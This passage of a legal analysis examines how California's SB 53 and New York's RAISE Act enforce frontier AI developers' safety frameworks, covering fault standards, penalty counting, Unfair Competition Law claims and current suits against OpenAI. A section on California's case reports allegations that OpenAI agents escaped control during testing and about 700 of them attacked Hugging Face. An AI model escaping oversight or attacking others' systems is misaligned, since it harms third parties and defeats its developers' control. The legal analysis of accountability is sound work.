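
The table applies both views of the duty to comply, and the false-statement rule, to four developers that made firm promises.

| What happened | Duty to comply under strict liability | Duty to comply if fault is required | False-statement rule |
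|---|---|---|---|
| **Misreading.** The framework requires biological-weapons tests after every "major update". Staff think this means a new generation of models and skip the tests after a long round of further training. The company says it followed its framework. A court later finds that the training was a major update. | Violation | No violation if the staff's reading was reasonable | No violation if the staff's reading was honest and reasonable |
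| **Contractor's error.** The framework requires a 600-question test. The laboratory's software stops after 300 questions, but the laboratory reports all 600 and the company publishes that figure. | Violation | Depends on whether the laboratory's carelessness counts as the company's | No violation unless the company should have noticed |
| **Emergency.** The framework requires outside testing of every modified model. Criminals are using a flaw in the current model to attack hospitals, so the company releases a corrected version that night without the test, and says so. | Violation, unless a court accepts a defence of necessity | Depends on what kind of fault is required | No violation, because the statement is true |
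| **Sincere claim.** An engineer skips a required security review and signs the form anyway. The chief executive, relying on a memo from compliance staff, tells a newspaper that the company has always followed its framework. | Violation, because of the skipped review | Probably a violation, because the engineer acted deliberately | No violation if the memo was a reasonable basis for the claim |

In the misreading case, the staff's belief about the framework doesn't change what it requires, though a lack of fair notice might still prevent a penalty. The company's public statement is easier to defend if "major update" could plausibly mean what the staff thought it meant, but harder if an engineer had objected to that reading and nobody answered her.

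A company can protect itself by publishing its interpretation along with its claim of compliance. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex by explaining in the system card why it thought the disputed safeguards weren't required. If the Midas Project was right about the framework, OpenAI still failed to comply despite its explanation. But readers could see what OpenAI meant by compliance, so it would be harder to argue that OpenAI had misled them.

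The contractor case shows that a fault requirement might not help a developer much. The company may have chosen a good laboratory and supervised it sensibly, but the laboratory was careless, and courts often refuse to let a business escape a safety duty by hiring someone else to perform it. The company's published figure of 600 was false, but the company was entitled to trust a competent laboratory's report unless the results file it received plainly contained only 300 answers.

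The emergency raises a harder problem for anyone who wants to read fault into the Act. The company knew it was departing from its framework, so it would be liable if fault meant knowledge, but it might not be if fault meant carelessness, because releasing the correction may have been the most careful thing to do. The contractor case can have the opposite result, since a company that failed to notice the missing answers was careless but didn't know it was departing from its framework. A court that required fault would have to choose between these meanings without guidance from the Act.

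Under strict liability, the company's best hope is necessity, a general defence for someone who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. The defence usually fails if there was a lawful alternative. Here the company could have switched the model off until the laboratory was available, unless the hospitals also depended on the model. It could also have avoided the violation by spending an hour drafting an emergency exception and publishing the amended framework before the release, because SB 53 requires no waiting period. Writing the exception in advance would have been better still.

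In the last case, the skipped review, not the interview, breached the duty to comply, and a company is ordinarily responsible for what its employees deliberately do at work. Whether the interview violated the false-statement rule depends partly on whose good faith counts. The exception is about whether the statement was made honestly and reasonably, and the chief executive made it, though the attorney general could argue that the company knew the truth because its engineer did. A better way to account for the engineer's knowledge is to ask whether the company had a reasonable way of finding out about skipped reviews before the chief executive spoke. It probably did if compliance staff had checked the records for each release, but probably not if they had only asked managers whether everything was fine. Either way, she can't repeat the claim in good faith once she learns about the skipped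 review.

### Good faith and the size of the penalty

Even under strict liability, good faith can reduce the penalty a developer pays. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill's middle category covered violations with more "potential harm or culpability", so it treated blame as part of how serious a violation was. Lawmakers later replaced the categories with the word "severity", and nothing suggests that they meant to make blame irrelevant. This history weighs against an objection the attorney general might raise, that the Act refers to the severity of the *violation* and a missed test is equally severe whether the company forgot it or chose to skip it.

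The deleted categories could serve as a rough guide. The company whose laboratory made an undetectable error would deserve a very small penalty if the full test later showed that the model was safe. If the missing 300 questions would have revealed a serious danger, the penalty should be larger, but still much smaller than for a company that knew about the error. Courts shouldn't treat the old figures as limits, because the legislature removed them.

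The company's response after discovering the mistake is also evidence of its good faith. A company that ran the missing questions within a week and published the results can cite the correction period in the July draft, which would have spared some first offenders any penalty. Under the enacted version, a prompt correction can only reduce the penalty.

### Relying on lawyers and auditors

If a developer skips a test before a release because its lawyers wrongly said the framework didn't require it, their advice is no defence under strict liability, because it doesn't change what the framework requires. The advice might help if a court required fault, and it could reduce the penalty.

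Legal advice is more useful under the false-statement rule. A company that asked for advice before speaking, gave its lawyers all the relevant facts and followed their advice has good evidence of honesty. Whether the company acted reasonably depends on the question it asked. A lawyer can say whether a long round of training counts as a "major update" under the framework, but not whether a filter stops requests for nerve agents. But a company that uses its lawyers' advice as a defense generally has to disclose that advice, including any warnings it would have preferred to keep confidential.

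An outside auditor's report can support a public claim of compliance, but only for what the auditor examined. A report that covers the period up to June doesn't support a claim about a model the company released in September. If the auditor saw only board minutes and published policies, the company can't reasonably cite the report as proof that its engineers ran every test.

An audit could also hurt the developer. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they followed their frameworks. It contains no protection for a developer that relied on a favourable report. The verifier would also have to identify unclear passages in the framework and any public statements by the developer that were inconsistent with the verifier's findings. A company that left an unclear passage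 alone after such a report would struggle to argue that its later misreading of that passage was reasonable.

### New York's wording

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, contains an exception that is almost word for word the same as California's and also applies only to the subdivision on false statements. The duty to comply has no exception in either state, so the argument for strict liability is at least as strong in New York. New York's incident-reporting deadline can start when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which again shows that the drafters could write a reasonableness standard when they wanted one.

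The amendment made New York's false-statement rule stricter, although it weakened the Act overall. According to the National Law Review, the earlier version barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in documents produced under the Act. A company that carelessly published a false statement it believed to be true would not have violated that rule. Now it would, because an honest statement also has to be reasonable. The present rule isn't limited to such documents, so it could also cover the chief executive's newspaper interview.

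New York's law, unlike California's, provides that a developer may argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for harm resulting from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. This might help the company whose laboratory made a mistake if someone was later injured. But the provision concerns responsibility for harm, and a developer can fail to comply without harming anyone. The developer could use it to argue for a smaller penalty, but probably not to deny that it broke its framework.

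### Federal standards and federal contracts

Some summaries of SB 53 suggest a broader defense. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) describes a "safe harbor" for developers that comply with a federal law or guidance document that California's Office of Emergency Services has designated. A reader could easily conclude that complying with that law or document satisfies the whole Act.

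A developer that follows the designated federal document is only "deemed in compliance with this section", which is section 22757.13 on incident reports. Section 22757.12 covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the false-statement rule, so a developer could follow the federal document fully and still be liable for skipping a test that its framework required.

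New York's version has the same limit, and it is more obvious there because the text refers specifically to the subdivision on incident reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* accurately describes the federal route as covering "certain reporting obligations". New York also requires developers that use this route to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California doesn't require a copy, so its officials might not receive the report.

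The federal route can increase a developer's legal risk. If the designated standard allows only five days to report an incident, a developer that chose that standard and reports on the tenth day violates SB 53, even though it would have met California's own deadline. The developer can't plead good faith, because the exception for honest and reasonable statements doesn't cover late reports. It can withdraw its declaration, but the Act has no provision stating that withdrawal excuses an earlier failure.

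A contract with the federal government may give a developer a better defence. Under section 5(d), SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of such a contract. Unlike the good-faith exception, this provision covers the duty to comply with the framework. Suppose a defence agency's contract forbids a developer to show a model to anyone without a security clearance, but the developer has promised in its framework to have an outside laboratory test every model. If no qualified laboratory has cleared staff, the developer can't meet both commitments, and the contract would probably excuse it from the test. If a qualified laboratory does have cleared staff, there is no strict conflict, and the developer has to hire that laboratory or amend its framework.

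## Enforcement by the attorney general and civil penalties

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers. Only the attorney general can sue to recover it, so a developer that has broken its framework and has no defence pays no penalty unless the attorney general sues. Customers, competitors, victims of AI-assisted attacks and county district attorneys can't recover this penalty.

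New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, but the attorney general brings lawsuits to enforce it.

Both maximums apply per violation, and neither legislature explained how to count violations.

### Three releases and four risk categories

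Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give every new model a risk tier in each of four categories, then releases three models without any tiers. The Midas Project's September allegation against OpenAI is similar, except that OpenAI's FGF has tiers for only three categories. A court could count the violations in three ways. Each percentage is the maximum penalty as a share of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large.

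| What counts as a violation | Number | California maximum | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to stop assigning tiers | 1 | $1 million (0.2%) | $1 million (0.2%) |
| Each release without tiers | 3 | $3 million (0.6%) | $7 million (1.4%) |
| Each missing tier | 12 | $12 million (2.4%) | $34 million (6.8%) |

In the New York figures, every violation after the first counts as subsequent, even if the attorney general sues over all of them at once. A developer would argue that a violation is subsequent only if a court has already penalised an earlier one, because the higher maximum is meant for companies that ignored a warning. If that reading is right, New York's maximums for a first lawsuit would be the same as California's.

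The framework called for tiers each time a model came out, so the developer had three opportunities to comply. The developer would argue that it committed only one violation because all three releases followed from a single decision. But under that count, a developer that had skipped the tiers once could skip them for every later model without increasing the maximum penalty.

The attorney general could answer that the developer promised twelve tiers and delivered none. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar way of counting in *People v. Superior Court* (1973). The state had accused Jayhill, which sold encyclopedias door to door, of telling customers several different lies. The court counted one violation per customer, however many lies each had heard. Counting releases rather than missing tiers would follow the same approach, though the comparison is loose because Jayhill's violations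 had individual victims and a missing tier usually has none.

Three violations is the most sensible count. Counting every tier would punish a developer for dividing its assessment into more categories, since a competitor that had promised one overall rating per model would face a quarter of the maximum penalty for omitting that rating.

The attorney general might still count six violations for three releases, because a missing tier could also breach the separate duty to publish a compliant transparency report. A court might reasonably impose only one penalty per release, because a single omission caused both violations. SB 53 doesn't set a daily penalty, so a developer that leaves a report uncorrected for a year hasn't obviously committed 365 violations.

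These totals are maximums, and they are low relative to a large developer's revenue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the highest California total is less than nine days' revenue. The largest developers earn many times more. If one of them could launch a profitable model a month earlier by skipping a month of outside testing, the penalty alone would often be too small to deter it.

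### Borrowing another statute

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) gives the state another way to sue. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can be "unlawful" because it violates another statute. Lawyers say the UCL "borrows" the other statute. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the UCL as intentionally broad.

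The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can use the UCL to seek injunctions, restitution and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can seek only injunctions and restitution, and they must have lost money or property because of the practice, a requirement voters added in 2004 through Proposition 64.

In *Stop Youth Addiction, Inc. v. Lucky Stores, Inc.* (1998), the California Supreme Court explained how borrowing works when the other statute gives the plaintiff no right to sue. A company called Stop Youth Addiction accused the supermarket chain Lucky of selling cigarettes to minors. A private company can't prosecute that crime, so it sued under the UCL. Lucky argued that the legislature had left enforcement to public officials, but the court let the suit continue because the legislature had not barred a UCL claim. Proposition 64 would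 now stop a plaintiff that had lost nothing, but it didn't change the rule on borrowing.

*Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) concerned the federal Truth in Savings Act, which requires banks to disclose fees and interest rates. Congress had let customers sue banks that broke the Act, then repealed that right. Bank of America customers who said the bank had not properly disclosed fee increases sued under the UCL instead. Justice Corrigan allowed the claim because Congress had removed its own remedy without barring state remedies, and had expressly preserved state laws consistent with the Act. She explained that a UCL plaintiff uses the borrowed statute only to establish what is unlawful, and that the remedies come from the UCL.

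### Does "only" block a UCL claim?

SB 53's penalty must be recovered in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General". A developer would argue that the legislature chose one enforcer and one scale of penalties, and that a plaintiff shouldn't be able to avoid them by suing under a more general law such as California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). UCL remedies are available in addition to those under other California laws "unless otherwise expressly provided", and the developer would argue that the word "only" expressly provides otherwise.

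The developer could add that allowing a UCL claim would have large consequences. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court let a district attorney seek UCL penalties for violations across the state. If district attorneys can base UCL claims on violations of SB 53, any of California's 58 district attorneys could sue a frontier developer over its framework, and the word "only" would have little effect. Neither the supermarket case nor the bank case involved a clause like SB 53's.

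The text better supports allowing claims under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) that borrow violations of SB 53. SB 53's enforcement clause restricts who can recover "a civil penalty described in this section", and a UCL penalty or injunction is a different remedy. Section 5(c) also makes SB 53's duties cumulative with those under other laws and preserves existing remedies. The California legislature used much clearer language to prevent borrowing in the California Consumer Privacy Act, which provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. The legislature didn't use that language in SB 53 in 2025, although it was available as a model.

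The attorney general can therefore probably borrow SB 53. The single-enforcer argument barely applies when the attorney general sues, because the legislature chose that office to enforce the statute. District attorneys can probably borrow it too, though a court worried about conflicting interpretations might hesitate to let them.

A private plaintiff would also have to prove a loss. Suppose a hospital pays for a model because the developer's framework promises outside testing, and later learns that no test took place. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even if the locks worked. The hospital could make the same argument. Someone who has never paid the developer would find it much harder to prove a loss.

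The UCL might also weaken SB 53's good-faith exception. An honest and reasonable statement doesn't violate the false-statement rule, so the attorney general couldn't base a UCL claim on a violation of that rule. But a business practice can also be "fraudulent" under the UCL if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody meant it to. The developer would answer that the legislature chose to protect honest mistakes. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court said that a plaintiff can't use the UCL against conduct that another law clearly permits, but that failing to prohibit conduct is different from permitting it. That distinction favours the attorney general, because SB 53's exception only makes the ban inapplicable. Still, a court might think it strange to penalise a statement that the more specific law excuses.

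### California's case against OpenAI

California has already used the UCL against a frontier developer. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and his office added that it was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws. The office served its subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded to the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The power to demand records before suing is one of the main advantages of a public enforcer, but a company can still slow the process.

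California filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

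The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models and then missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds much like a breach of the duty to comply. But it makes this allegation while arguing that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, and the introduction to the complaint doesn't identify the policies. They could include the FGF, the Preparedness Framework or instructions that OpenAI never published. Breaking any of them could help show that a public assurance was misleading, whether or not SB 53 made the policy binding.

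The complaint's caption lists UCL and public nuisance claims, but neither the caption nor the introductory allegations cite SB 53. The state may still rely on SB 53 later in the complaint, where a plaintiff can identify the laws its UCL claim borrows. News accounts, including Xinhua's and Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), describe the UCL claim without mentioning SB 53. If the state relies on SB 53, the court may have to interpret "comply". Otherwise, the state could win on deception or nuisance without the court deciding what a framework requires.

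The state is seeking up to $2,500 for each UCL violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents and held both defendants responsible for all of them, the maximum would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for one violation. Counting misleading statements instead could produce a far larger total. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted tens of thousands of deceptive communications as violations. OpenAI's assurances reached a very large audience, but the state would have to persuade the court to count them similarly.

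Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with the attorney general's office on safety standards for the whole industry. In August OpenAI had said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet restrictions and adding monitoring.

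Arguing that other labs have the same problem is fair as a matter of policy, but it is a weak legal defence. An official who can't sue every lab at once has to choose which to sue first. To defeat a case on the grounds of selective enforcement, a defendant generally has to show that the government chose to sue it for an improper reason, such as the defendant's political views.

### The advocacy groups' case

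Four days before California sued, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) brought their own UCL case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups ask the court to halt further development of advanced AI models, as the Associated Press also reported in *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026).

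The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement in a securities filing that insurers might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. They argue that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems.

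Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape control. The list doesn't include failing to follow a safety framework. A developer could follow its framework and still do all five, so the nonprofits are asking for much more than SB 53 requires.

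Private plaintiffs also have to prove that they lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to respond to a threat to its mission, and not merely to prepare a lawsuit. The decision helps advocacy groups get into court, but they still have to show that the practices they object to are unlawful. A judge may well doubt that a private UCL case is the right way to decide whether five companies can continue building AI.

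### Orders to change conduct

Both suits include requests for court orders, which may matter more to a large developer than penalties. SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention injunctions. The attorney general could ask a court to use its general powers to issue one, but the UCL expressly authorises an injunction against an unlawful practice, which is another reason to plead both statutes.

A developer may be able to weaken an injunction to follow its framework by amending the framework. Suppose a judge orders a developer not to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it, because the developer promised that test in its framework. The developer could remove the promise, publish the amended framework with a justification, and ask the judge to lift the order. SB 53 would no longer require the test. The judge could keep the order in force while deciding whether the amendment was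 valid, but would need another legal ground to make the testing requirement permanent.

A developer can't escape a nuisance order by editing its safety framework, because the order depends on the danger to the public. But to get the order, the state has to prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, which is much harder than proving that a developer skipped a test. On a UCL claim based on deception, a court could order OpenAI to stop making misleading statements about its safeguards, and OpenAI could obey by improving the safeguards or by saying less about them.

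### Discretion and delay

The attorney general doesn't have to sue over every violation. For example, the office's silence after the Midas Project's February allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't establish that OpenAI complied. The office may have found no violation, but it may also have lacked evidence, had more urgent cases or still been investigating.

Nobody can force the attorney general's office to seek SB 53's penalty, and the office needs technical staff to do so competently. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A few specialists would help with records and test results, but the companies could still spend far more than the office on a single case.

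SB 53 sets no deadline for suing, so California's general one-year limit on actions for penalties owed to the state probably applies. If it does, the time to seek a penalty over the February release of GPT-5.3-Codex would ordinarily run out in February 2027. A UCL claim has a four-year limit. An attorney general who needs 18 months to get internal messages might therefore be too late to seek the $1 million penalty but still be able to bring a UCL claim based on the SB 53 violation, seeking an injunction and the smaller penalty.

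### Federal preemption

SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. As of mid-November 2026, Congress hadn't passed a comprehensive AI bill, although Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic supported one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the threat to these laws depends on what judges decide or Congress enacts.

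The wording of any federal law would determine how much California could still enforce. If Congress displaced only state laws written specifically for frontier models, SB 53's duty to comply would disappear, and a plaintiff couldn't borrow it as the basis for a UCL claim. California could probably still sue a developer that deceived its customers, because the UCL's ban on fraudulent practices applies to every business. A broader federal law might block that claim too. Federal airline law ended the Delta privacy case even though California had sued under the UCL.

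### One enforcer or several

There are good reasons to give one public office control over SB 53 cases. The law is new, it doesn't define "comply", and different plaintiffs might ask courts to adopt conflicting readings of the same framework. One office can take consistent positions and publish guidance. It can also ignore trivial breaches, which is especially useful if a developer can breach the duty to comply without being at fault. If competitors and professional plaintiffs could collect $1 million for every missed form, developers would have a strong incentive to delete useful commitments from their frameworks.

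The main argument against having a single enforcer is that if it doesn't act, nobody else can seek the penalty. The attorney general is an elected official with many other responsibilities, in a state whose economy depends heavily on these companies. Officials in other states seem willing to act. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and Bot Mutiny reports that eight more states sued the company in October.

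California has tried a compromise between public and private enforcement in another area of law. Under Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, a private person who wants to sue in the public interest must first notify the attorney general and local prosecutors, and can sue after 60 days if no public prosecutor has taken up the case. Successful private plaintiffs keep a quarter of the penalties, which has encouraged many lawsuits over minor violations.

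The legislature could adopt the notice period for SB 53 without the financial reward, and let private plaintiffs seek only an order to comply. This would work best for breaches that an outsider can see, such as a missing tier in a published report. A nonprofit that suspected a safety committee of approving a model without reading the test results would have a harder time, because it couldn't subpoena the company's messages before deciding whether to sue.
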